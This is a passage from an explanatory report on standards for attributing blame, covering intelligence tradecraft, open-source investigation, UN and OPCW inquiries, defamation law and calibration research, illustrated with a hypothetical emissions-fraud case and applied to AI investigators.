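The directive does not cover purely law-enforcement information. Police analysts have their own rules in *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), from the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts (IALEIA), and these are stricter on some points. Analysts must label opinions as opinions and keep them out of the factual part of the report. They must include any exculpatory evidence they find. If they learn after releasing a report that the information behind it is inaccurate, they should make every reasonable effort to tell recipients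 that they have withdrawn the report. A separate factual part would be especially useful in an AI investigator's report, because a person or another program could check it line by line against the preserved evidence.

### Confidence levels without definitions

The 2007 directive required analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the levels. According to the National Intelligence University paper, most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about how to choose among them. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the judgment needed, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Two agencies could therefore agree on everything in the case against Norvane and still report different levels of confidence.

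In 2013, after complaints from senior readers, a deputy director told analysts to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements in the President's daily briefing and some other products. This became the 2015 rule against combining them in one sentence, but the directive still does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and analysts appeared to be choosing "moderate" by default. The paper's question for readers is whether the agencies should improve the guidance, rework the levels, replace them or do nothing.

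The authors also raise a harder problem, which is that much of what makes a judgment probable also makes it well founded. They consider it reasonable to write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia. They call it nonsensical to write, with low confidence, that Sylvania will *almost certainly* invade, since thin evidence should not make anyone nearly certain. Yet Michael Hayden's judgment on al-Kibar took almost this form, and President Bush found it useful, probably because Hayden explained why his confidence was low. An investigator who explains a confidence level gives readers more information than one who only states it.

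ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution defines three levels of confidence. High confidence means the evidence puts the judgment beyond reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence supports one conclusion, but significant gaps remain. An analyst can apply these definitions, but they repeat the old confusion between confidence and probability, because "beyond reasonable doubt" describes how probable a conclusion is. Under the guide, an analyst who had studied a case exhaustively and found the odds even could not report that finding with high confidence.

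The guide lists five kinds of evidence for naming a culprit: the attacker's usual methods, the infrastructure used, the malware, the attacker's intent, and reports from outsiders such as security companies. The case against Norvane has good evidence of only one kind, infrastructure. Intent is legitimate evidence, but using it can make an argument circular. An investigator might name Norvane partly because it stood to escape a fine, then conclude that it must have wanted to escape the fine because it was the culprit.

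### Holding AI tools to the standards

McMahon, a US intelligence analyst who wrote his report at Harvard's Belfer Center, worked out what an AI tool would have to do to meet the standards on separating information from judgment and on considering alternatives. It would have to cite documents that the analyst can open, mark which words come directly from them, and avoid characterizing facts unless asked. His example is a surveillance report on an espionage suspect who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that summarizes this as driving "evasively" has replaced three observations with an inference about purpose. McMahon would let the tool suggest that the suspect was practicing counter-surveillance if it also gave the observations and cited a source on what counter-surveillance looks like. If a second report showed that somebody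 else had been driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusions.

The tool would have to explain why each alternative is less persuasive than the main judgment, and whether the weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis. McMahon recommended an experiment on these points. He also wanted ODNI to amend the directive so that analysts who use generative AI rely on their own judgment and can explain their reasoning. He was worried by studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own.

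ODNI left the directive's wording unchanged and issued a separate directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that their staff can meet the analytic standards. Staff remain accountable for analysis that uses AI and must be able to challenge or reject its output. Recipients should normally learn when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Most of this does not apply to a free public chatbot that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article, argues that analysts should also have to document the data a model drew on, the prompts they gave it and why they chose that model.

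Such records would help someone reconstruct how a report came about, but they would not show whether the model put each statement in the right category. Language models easily produce headings such as "Facts", "Assumptions" and "Judgments", but it is harder to notice that "Norvane's server", under "Facts", has been shortened to "Norvane". In Air University's research question *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff asks how anyone could verify that a model complies. The staff notes that a model can give different answers to identical inputs and invent sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did the same.

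With ODNI's support, John Borek and Seth Marcotte scored reports by Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the scale ODNI uses to evaluate analysts' work, and compared the results with those of human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models had trouble describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and distinguishing facts from assumptions and judgments. They did best on analysis of alternatives, relevance and clear argument. A report can therefore read well and list several hypotheses but still separate facts from judgments poorly, which is dangerous when the report accuses someone. The result is at least ten months old, so newer models may do better. Van Gelder (2019) also asks, in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, whether the scale is reliable or valid.

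CyberThreat-Eval, a test described by Palmieri and colleagues, used a different scale and produced similar results. Experts judged models on a security team's real workflow, partly by whether the models expressed appropriate confidence. The models were adequate at picking out relevant articles, but none drafted reports to a standard that analysts would accept on complex attribution. The strongest models tested were of the GPT-4 class, which is several generations old.

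Agencies may soon use AI to enforce the standards as well. Ujasusi's *CIA’s First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report*, a blog post, describes a CIA plan for AI assistants that would compare drafts with the tradecraft standards and leave the final decision to human analysts. If Borek and Marcotte's result still holds, these assistants would be least reliable on the standards that matter most for accusations.

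### The case against Norvane, rewritten

"Norvane changed the entries" breaks most of these rules in four words. A version that follows them might read:

> Someone acting for Norvane likely changed 41 entries in the emissions database on 3 March. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on two records, and neither shows who was using the server. The database's log shows that the requests came from a single address, and the cloud company's billing records list Norvane as the customer renting the server at that address on that day. The cloud company has no evident reason to misstate who its customers are, but the database's administrators can edit the log, and we have not compared it with a backup. We assume that the log is intact and that no outsider had the server's key. An outsider with the key could have sent the same requests, so if one had it, we would no longer consider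 it likely that Norvane was responsible. We consider an intrusion unlikely because we have found no report of a stolen key, but we have not seen Norvane's access records. A session by a Norvane employee that night would strengthen our judgment, and a log-in from an unfamiliar address would weaken it.

"Likely" is the right term for the earlier estimate of 0.64, which allows for doubt about the log. "Most likely" would have been worse because it is not on the scale and, where there are several suspects, could describe one with a probability of 30%.

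The rewritten version makes no claim about motive, and an ODNI reviewer might object to that, since analysts should give every judgment that would be useful to the reader. But the scale allows an analyst to write either "If Norvane made the changes, it likely did so to escape a fine" (0.6) or "It is unlikely that Norvane falsified the entries to escape a fine" (0.38). Both sentences follow from the same estimates, but the first sounds like an accusation and the second almost like an acquittal. The directive does not settle which to use. The safest course is to give both, with their numbers, and to mention the faulty script.

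Analysts also have to decide for themselves what counts as underlying information. The rewritten version treats the rental record as information, but "Norvane was renting the server" is an inference from what the cloud company wrote down, and an investigator who suspected identity theft would have to present it as one. Analysts also may include personal details only for a specific analytic purpose, so if the access records pointed to a particular employee, they would have to decide whether the regulator needed the name.

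The directive also sets no minimum probability for naming a culprit. A judgment that a company is 30% likely to be responsible satisfies it as well as one at 90%, if the analyst words and supports the judgment properly. An investigator who intends to publish therefore has to take the threshold for an accusation from another source.

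## How open-source investigators, fact-finding bodies and courts divide the same claims

A standard of proof is the strength of evidence that a body requires before it states a conclusion. ODNI sets none for naming a culprit, but courts and UN inquiries need one because their conclusions can lead to people losing their freedom or reputation. These bodies have also long separated what happened from who is to blame, although they divide the two differently.

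### The Berkeley Protocol

Investigators of war crimes often can't visit the scene, so they work from videos, posts and satellite images. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) explains how to do this in a way that courts can use. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley.

Before searching, investigators write down which facts they have established, what they are assuming and what they don't know. When they find a relevant page, they save at least its address, its source code and a dated image of the whole page. They should also compute a hash, a short string derived from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. They store one copy untouched, work on duplicates, and record everyone who handles the item. If the administrators of the emissions database later edited its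 log, an investigator who had done all this could prove that the log had changed, but could not use the hash to detect edits made before copying it.

Verification covers the source, the file and the content. To check the source, investigators try to find out who made or posted the item, which OHCHR calls "attribution analysis". This is another sense of "attribution", since identifying who uploaded a video of a shooting does not identify who fired. They also check what else that person has posted and who pays them. To check the file, they look for signs of editing and for hidden data such as the time of creation, though social media platforms often remove this data. To check the content, they compare landmarks with maps and shadows with the claimed time, check whether the item is internally consistent, and look for outside confirmation. OHCHR urges special caution about identifying a person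 from an image, which usually requires a trained forensic expert.

In the analysis phase, investigators combine the verified items, for example by mapping incidents or working out who commands whom. To draw conclusions about responsibility, they use the distinction in international criminal law between crime-based evidence and linkage evidence. Crime-based evidence shows that a crime took place, including who did what, where and when. Linkage evidence connects the crime to someone who may not have committed it directly, such as a commander. It might show that the commander controlled the troops, or knew of their crimes and did nothing.

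The line between crime-based and linkage evidence falls later than the line between a finding and an attribution. In Norvane's case, evidence of who was at the keyboard would be crime-based, and only the connection to the company's managers would need linkage evidence. Evidence of what the managers knew would also count as linkage, so an attribution to them and a claim about their state of mind could depend on the same few messages. An AI investigator that sorted its evidence into these two categories could still mix findings about what was done with attributions of who did it.

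OHCHR wants reports to describe the method in enough detail for others to repeat it, admit gaps, include evidence in the accused's favor and mark which statements are the investigators' opinions. Investigators should test several hypotheses and avoid overstating their conclusions. A criminal court requires stronger evidence than a commission of inquiry does.

### Bellingcat and the missile launcher

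On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators founded that week, spent years tracing a Buk mobile missile launcher that people had photographed and filmed in the area.

One video showed a Buk missile launcher on a truck, apparently with a missile missing. Russia's defense ministry cited an address on a billboard to claim that the video was filmed in a town held by the Ukrainian government. Bellingcat and other volunteers established that it was filmed at a junction in separatist-held Luhansk by matching the billboard, the overhead wires and the buildings. To work out when other images were taken, they used the direction of shadows on streets whose orientation they knew, along with posts that residents wrote as the launcher passed.

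Bellingcat identified the launcher by comparing it with a Buk that people had filmed in a Russian military convoy the month before. Both had a three-digit number with the middle digit worn away, and the same distinctive marks and damage along the side. Bellingcat traced the convoy to an air defense brigade based in Kursk.

The people were harder to identify, because soldiers' social media pages could show who served in the brigade but not who was in the launcher on 17 July. When Bellingcat published a report on the brigade in 2016, it hid most of the soldiers' names and faces and gave the full version to the Dutch-led criminal investigation.

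Bellingcat marked the matching features in its published comparisons and gave the locations, so readers could check them against a satellite map. Readers could also disagree with one step without discarding the rest. For example, they could accept the identification of the junction in Luhansk while distrusting the evidence from shadows, or accept both and still doubt that the launcher came from Kursk.

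In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder for the downing of flight MH17 and acquitted a fourth. It could not establish who had fired the missile. The judges thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but held that this did not remove the intent to kill the people on board. An investigator who writes about intent therefore has to specify what the person intended, because "they meant to shoot down an airliner" would have been a poor description of this crime.

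### Generative AI and repeatable checks

Bellingcat's method works because a stranger can repeat it. Generative AI weakens the method because it can produce false images that contain real landmarks, and because investigators may accept model results that nobody can reproduce.

WITNESS staff, writing for the Reuters Institute, tested the first problem with a picture of a shopping center in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025. They edited the picture so that the building looked intact and added a security-camera timestamp of 15 October 2025. Google's Gemini treated the shadows and street activity as support for the false time. It mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the picture showed the building as it looked now. In another test, they added an Arabic sign and military uniforms to a photograph of floods in Spain, and Gemini confidently placed it in Morocco after an earthquake.

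The second problem appeared with a picture labeled "10 October 2025, Gaza". On 11 October none of the models tested flagged the label as doubtful, but later tests produced better answers. Newer models may well detect all these fakes, but their verdicts still won't be repeatable, because an investigator who reruns the check a year later may get a different answer from a different model, with no way to see which piece of evidence changed the result.

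An AI investigator can avoid much of this by publishing the comparison instead of its verdict. Rather than writing only "This is Luhansk", it can give the junction's coordinates and say that the billboard, wires and corner building match an earlier photograph, so that readers can check the match without relying on the model. OHCHR similarly expects users or developers to be able to explain in court any automated process they relied on. The comparison still shows only that the picture fits the place, so investigators now have more reason to look for the original file and the person who recorded it. White notes in *Closing cases with open-source* that international tribunals have had few opportunities to decide when to admit such user-made material, so it is hard to predict how judges will treat AI-assisted checks of it.

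### Admiralty grades

An investigator also has to tell readers how far to trust each item. British naval intelligence devised a system for this around the start of the Second World War, and NATO countries still use versions of it. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). Analysts use F when they cannot judge the source and 6 when they cannot judge the information.

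Analysts rate the source separately from the claim because a source's general reliability doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true. Suppose an employee whom Norvane dismissed, and who has misled reporters before, says the company ordered the edits. An analyst might grade this D3, meaning that the source is not usually reliable and the claim is possibly true. If the order then turned up in the company's messages, the claim's rating would improve to 1 and the source's would stay at D.

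Analysts find it hard to rate a source and its information separately. Studies of US Army intelligence in the 1960s and 1970s found that people mostly chose matching pairs such as B2 or C3, which suggests that they let their opinion of the source decide both ratings. A single letter for reliability also can't show that a source such as Norvane's cloud company can be excellent on one question and useless on another. Analysts may mistake copies of a single post for independent confirmation and give the claim the top number, "confirmed". A good forgery can also get a high grade, because its maker designed it to agree with what analysts already believe.

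The grades rate an item of information, not the inference someone draws from it, and this further limit matters for accusations. Norvane's rental record might deserve a B2, but a report that concludes "Norvane changed the entries (B2)" applies that grade to a claim the record does not contain.

### Two questions for separate teams

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, went further and gave the two questions to different teams. From 2014 its Fact-Finding Mission examined whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but it had no authority to say who used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to find out who was responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and Islamic State for others. The mechanism closed after Russia, Syria's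 ally, vetoed attempts to extend its mandate in late 2017.

On 7 April 2018, an attack killed 43 people in Douma. The Fact-Finding Mission found "reasonable grounds" to say that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon (Diplomat Magazine, *OPCW Issues Fact-Finding Mission Report on Chemical Weapons Use Allegation in Douma*, 2019). The words "as a weapon" describe a purpose, so even this finding included some inference about intent.

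By then the OPCW's members had voted, 82 to 24, to let it identify perpetrators itself. Russia argued that this power belonged to the Security Council, where it has a veto. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. According to its third report (OPCW, 2023), the team concentrated on incidents where the Fact-Finding Mission had already established use or likely use of chemical weapons. Al-Monitor (2023) reported that for Douma the team considered 70 environmental and biomedical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images and models of how the gas spread. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders on the town.

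Even this team cannot decide whether any individual was criminally responsible or make a final finding that Syria had broken the treaty, its coordinators said in remarks published by the OPCW (2023). Courts decide criminal responsibility, and the OPCW's member states decide whether Syria broke the treaty.

"Reasonable grounds" was the standard for both the finding that chlorine was used and the attribution, so readers can't tell from the phrase which conclusion is better supported. The attribution depends on the finding, so it can't be more probable. The OPCW calls "reasonable grounds" the usual standard for international inquiries, but readers would learn more from a separate probability estimate for each conclusion.

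The Douma case also shows that the two questions can be hard to keep apart. Only the government's side was flying helicopters there, so evidence that the cylinders fell from the air was also evidence of who dropped them. In an assessment leaked in 2019, an OPCW employee judged it more probable that the cylinders were placed by hand. The organization's director-general said that the assessment pointed toward attribution, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, and had it passed to the new team. Critics accused the OPCW of suppressing dissent. The new team later investigated claims that the attack was staged and found nothing to support them. An investigator who limits a report to what happened should still include evidence on *how* it happened, even when it points to somebody.

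### When UN commissions name people

UN commissions of inquiry usually handle both questions themselves. OHCHR guidance divides their analysis into three levels: whether an event occurred, whether it broke the law, and who was responsible. Writers of ordinary reports can easily overlook the legal level. "Murder" and "fraud" are legal conclusions that include a state of mind, so a writer who puts "fraudulent entries" in the factual part makes a claim about intent without noticing.

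Investigators should try to confirm each piece of information with two other independent and reliable sources, although one may be enough if the original source is good. The standard of proof varies:

| Body | Question | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Syria, from 2011 | Did an incident occur? | Reasonable grounds to believe it did |
| Commission on Libya, 2011 | Did a violation occur? | Balance of probabilities |
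| Commission on Darfur, 2004 | Whom should it identify as a suspect? | Reliable material tending to show that a person "may reasonably be suspected" |
| International criminal courts | Is this individual guilty? | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The balance of probabilities means more likely than not. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard and has no agreed number. The Darfur standard supports a weaker claim than the others, since it can be true that someone "may reasonably be suspected" even if they turn out to be innocent. Newspapers are unlikely to preserve the difference when they print a list of names. The Darfur commission dealt with this by giving the UN Secretary-General a sealed list of 51 people, which later went to the International Criminal Court. A commission on a 2009 massacre in Guinea used a similar standard but publicly named its main suspects, including the country's military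 ruler, Moussa Dadis Camara. A Guinean court convicted him of crimes against humanity in 2024.

Investigators have no settled rule on which course to take. *Who's Responsible?*, a 2018 study by OHCHR, found that half of such investigations since 2011 had some form of mandate to identify those responsible. It left each investigation to decide whether to name individuals or only their organization, with whom to share the names, and how to respect the presumption of innocence. A sealed list would suit many AI investigators. If Norvane's access records pointed to one employee, the investigator could describe the session in the published report and name the employee in a confidential annex for the regulator.

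### How separation can protect the guilty

People who have suffered an atrocity may see little use in a careful finding that it happened, because they usually know that already and often know who did it. Probert and Heyns, in *Commissions of inquiry*, ask whether these bodies are first steps toward accountability or "smokescreens for inaction". Brookings (2017) reports that states want commissions to promote accountability partly because fact-finding alone does not bring justice for victims. Governments with something to hide can exploit this by agreeing to an inquiry but denying it the power to assign blame.

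Syria's case supports the objection. At the time of the Douma attack, the Joint Investigative Mechanism had closed and the OPCW could not yet assign blame. The UN commission on Syria had a mandate to identify those responsible where possible, but the OPCW's attribution took almost five years. The United States, Britain and France blamed the government and bombed it within a week of the attack, so the separation left the earliest accusations to governments rather than to a body with a published standard of proof.

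But the harm came from denying the chemical weapons experts the power to determine who was responsible, and the two questions can be separated without doing that. The Fact-Finding Mission's finding did not depend on a view of who was guilty, and its samples and interviews were available when the new team needed them. National inquiries can also take on both questions. *National Commissions of Inquiry* contrasts one that had no power to determine responsibility with Britain's inquiry into the death of Baha Mousa, an Iraqi who died in British custody, which was instructed to do so.

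An AI investigator's report should name the culprit if the evidence meets the standard. If it doesn't, the report should say which records would settle who was responsible and who has the power to demand them. Training a model never to name anyone would protect wrongdoers, just as the veto protected Syria.

### How defamation law grades an accusation

An investigator who does name someone in public may have to defend the accusation in court. English judges sort accusations into three levels, known as the Chase levels after the Court of Appeal's *Chase v Newsgroup Newspapers Ltd* (2002). In that case a newspaper argued that there were reasonable grounds to suspect a nurse of helping to hasten patients' deaths. Applied to Norvane, the levels look like this:

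| Level | Meaning | Example | What the publisher must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guilt | "Norvane falsified its entries." | That Norvane did it |
| 2 | Reasonable grounds to suspect | "There is good reason to suspect Norvane." | Facts about Norvane's conduct that justify suspicion |
| 3 | Grounds to investigate | "The regulator should ask who used Norvane's server." | That there are grounds for an inquiry |

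The Law Gazette's *The three degrees, suspicious minds and hearsay* explains that a publisher defending a statement at the second level must point to conduct by which the accused brought suspicion on itself, and cannot rely on hearsay or on the mere existence of an official investigation. A publisher that reports "authorities suspect Norvane" and cites only the authorities could therefore fail in its defence, even if every quotation is accurate. An official investigation may be enough to defend a statement at the third level.

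In *TJM v Chief Constable* (2022), the High Court made clear that the levels are points on a continuum, so judges can choose a meaning between them. Judges ask what an ordinary reasonable reader would understand, and the author's intention is irrelevant, according to *When Does an Investigation Become Defamatory?*, the law firm Nelsons' account of a 2026 case. Adding "likely" to a sentence therefore does not guarantee the second level. If the summary at the top says that Norvane cheated, a judge may read the whole report as an allegation of guilt.

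In defamation cases, American courts first consider whether a statement asserts a fact. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a newspaper columnist had implied that a high school wrestling coach lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The newspaper argued that the column was opinion. The Supreme Court held that opinions have no blanket protection, because "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts which prove it. The test is whether the statement implies something that evidence could show to be true or false. "We believe Norvane falsified its data" does, while "Norvane's behavior is shabby" probably does not. American courts generally give more protection to an opinion if the writer states its factual basis fully and accurately, since readers can then judge it for themselves.

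These rules suit AI investigators' reports fairly well, and people have already sued over false statements by chatbots, but the rules set only a minimum standard. An English publisher can defend an allegation of guilt by proving it on the balance of probabilities, so the attribution to Norvane, with a probability of 0.64, might just meet that standard. An investigator who considered a false accusation nine times as bad as a missed one would want a probability of at least 0.9.

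### Asking the accused first

Journalists normally put serious allegations to their subject before publishing. British broadcasting rules call for an "appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". English judges have counted a request for comment in a newspaper's favor when deciding whether it reported responsibly on a matter of public interest. Contacting the subject first is not a universal legal duty. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights declined to make newspapers warn people before publishing stories about their private lives.

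The practice is fair to the accused, and it is also one of the easiest ways to find a mistake. Norvane can look up its own access records in an afternoon, while an outsider might never see them. In a useful request, the investigator would list the 41 entries, the date and the server, then ask who held the key and whether the upload script had changed. Asking "Did you falsify your data?" would produce only a denial. The investigator should save copies of the evidence before sending the request, in case someone deletes the originals.

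An AI investigator that works only from public material won't ask the accused for comment unless its developers add that step. The Berkeley Protocol leaves communication with individuals outside its scope because their answers are not open-source information. Someone also has to decide who sends the request, because an automated message accusing a company publishes the accusation if it reaches the wrong inbox.

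An accused party's reply belongs in the report next to the claim it answers, and needs checking like any other evidence. Google's explanation in the OpenStreetMap case was worth printing, even though it was unconfirmed. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since lawyers often advise innocent clients to say nothing.

The duty to treat the accused fairly continues after publication. In 2006 *The Times* reported that police were investigating a named detective, Sergeant Flood, for corruption. The police later found no evidence against him. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the public interest protected the original article. But the newspaper lost that protection for the copy on its website because it had left the article unchanged after learning that the police had cleared him.

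## Experiments on human analysts and their readers

A report can follow every rule on wording and still be wrong. Researchers have checked analysts' probabilities against the truth and found that accuracy depends heavily on how the analysts arrived at their estimates.

### How well calibrated analysts are

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa by 15 Canadian government analysts. The analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal versions of reports written between 2005 and 2011, and outside experts determined what had happened. The forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Giving every event a probability equal to the share of events that happened would have scored 0.24.

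The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that pushing each forecast away from 50%, for example from 75% to 90%, cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from about 13 percentage points to 5. They left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous, as well as forecasts worded with "could" or "might", which had no numbers. Counting the vaguely worded forecasts as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so omitting them doesn't explain the good result. Their larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), also found good calibration with some underconfidence.

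A much larger survey found the opposite. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners how likely various statements were to be true. One was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements respondents called 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. About two-thirds of respondents would have scored better by answering 50% to everything.

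Friedman randomly assigned some participants to spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been before they answered. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a real improvement for two minutes of reading, but both groups still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

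The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew well, their managers reviewed the drafts, and they expected to defend their forecasts. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions on many subjects. Because the two groups also answered different questions, it is unclear how much of the gap in calibration came from expertise, review or the difficulty of the questions. An AI investigator's first guess may also be calibrated differently from its finished report, so developers should measure the calibration of the report, which is what clients will read.

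They should also measure the direction of the error before correcting it. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worry that blanket warnings against overconfidence will mostly make analysts underconfident and their reports less informative.

Friedman also asked some officials questions such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the same questions with the groups reversed. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. So a client who asks only "How likely is it that Norvane did it?" may get an answer that is too high. Friedman recommends spreading the probability over several possibilities, which here would mean Norvane's staff,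 an intruder and anyone else with access to the server.

### Judgments without an answer key

About a quarter of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports explained past or current events, for instance by giving their probable cause. These judgments most resemble claims of attribution and intent, but Mandel and Barnes scored none of them. Friedman's survey shows that overconfidence extends to present facts, but he chose facts he could look up, and it may never be possible to look up whether Norvane's staff meant to escape a fine.

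Analysts could well be worse at judging motives than at forecasting, since they rarely learn when they were wrong about a motive. Scoring them only on cases that are eventually solved would not settle this, because those cases are probably easier than the rest. For example, a company that discussed its fraud in messages is easier to catch than one that didn't. Good calibration on forecasts is therefore only weak evidence that an investigator's accusations are well calibrated.

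### What a probability word loses

Analysts often have a number in mind and then write a word. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured what this costs, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range that a word covers. Under ODNI's scale, for example, a forecast of 93% is "very likely", which covers 80–95%, so it becomes 87.5%. They then recalculated the Brier scores. The table gives the median increase in error across the tournament's questions:

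| Categories left after rounding | Comparable wording | All forecasters | Best 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | ODNI's likelihood terms | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 3 | High, moderate or low confidence | 7.3% | 55% |
| 2 | "We assess that…" | 22% | 142% |

The best forecasters' errors increase by a large percentage partly because their original errors were so small. Even so, vague wording loses the most information when the forecaster is good. ODNI's seven terms reduce accuracy only slightly on average if readers know the scale and take the middle of each range.

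But a small average loss can matter a lot for an accusation. The 0.9 threshold for accusing Norvane falls inside the range for "very likely", so a reader who sees only those words can't tell whether the case meets the threshold.

Friedman and colleagues did the rounding by calculation and never showed the words to readers, so their figures leave out the effect of misunderstandings, which can do much more harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote this thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favorable.

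Readers may also fill in a vague phrase with what they already believe. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market by having people read the reports and state the probabilities the reports implied. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that these answers were strongly correlated with the same readers' personal forecasts. The reports might have persuaded the readers, but the correlation makes it doubtful that the answers measured what the reports meant.

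A percentage beside "a fair chance" would have told Kennedy what the Joint Chiefs believed, but it would not have made their belief more accurate. When the officials Friedman studied used words instead of numbers, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were still false. Numbers let someone check an investigator's calibration later, which is hard to do with a phrase like "a fair chance".

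Confidence levels also confuse readers when they replace probabilities. A 2017 US intelligence assessment concluded that Vladimir Putin had interfered in the 2016 presidential election and had wanted to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in the claim about his motive, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". As Friedman and colleagues point out, the key judgments used none of the standard likelihood terms. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the motive was less likely or only thought the evidence for it was weaker.

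The evidence that readers confuse likelihood with confidence is mostly anecdotal. The senior officials' complaints in the paper that ODNI released don't show how common the confusion is, or whether putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences reduces it.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also teach techniques meant to improve the judgment itself. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already believes. Analysts draw a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, then rate how well each item fits each hypothesis. They set aside items that fit every hypothesis equally well and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence *against* it. Finally, they check how much that conclusion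 depends on a few items and list future discoveries that would change it.

A small grid for Norvane might look like this, if the investigator had also found that the new figures were not a constant multiple of the old ones:

| Evidence | Staff falsified the figures | A script converted units wrongly | An intruder used a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests came from Norvane's server | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
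| All 41 figures fell | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The ratio of new to old figures varies | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The grid helps by making the investigator consider the script and the intruder, and the varying ratio correctly counts against the script. But staff and intruder remain tied, because the grid doesn't account for how common stolen keys are. An investigator using it would also set the server aside as uninformative, although the server had a likelihood ratio of 8 for Norvane over everyone else. Another investigator might mark the server "inconsistent" with an intruder, because few intruders could get in, and reach a different answer. Critics of ACH have complained that it doesn't explain how to make such ratings.

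*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of training in ACH and then had to use it, while the others could use any method. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, he most probably belonged to the Conda tribe (46%), with the Dengo next (31%).

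Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the right tribe, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts whose answers could be scored. The trained group was more thorough in some ways. Twenty-three of them identified all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the untrained analysts, and more of them considered which items distinguished the tribes. But only 3 used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. Only 5 trained analysts followed ACH's central instruction to base their conclusion solely on the evidence against each tribe.

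Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami's *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), a companion paper on the same experiment, examined the probabilities the analysts gave. The ACH group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. Because both papers draw on the same 50 people, they count as one piece of evidence against ACH.

The experiment may not have been a fair test of ACH, because the task came with exact probabilities, which real evidence seldom does, and the training lasted only half a day. With 25 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest benefit. Other trials have not found much benefit either. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith reported a test based on an intelligence scenario, in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier trial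 with 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without experience in analysis but not among experienced analysts.

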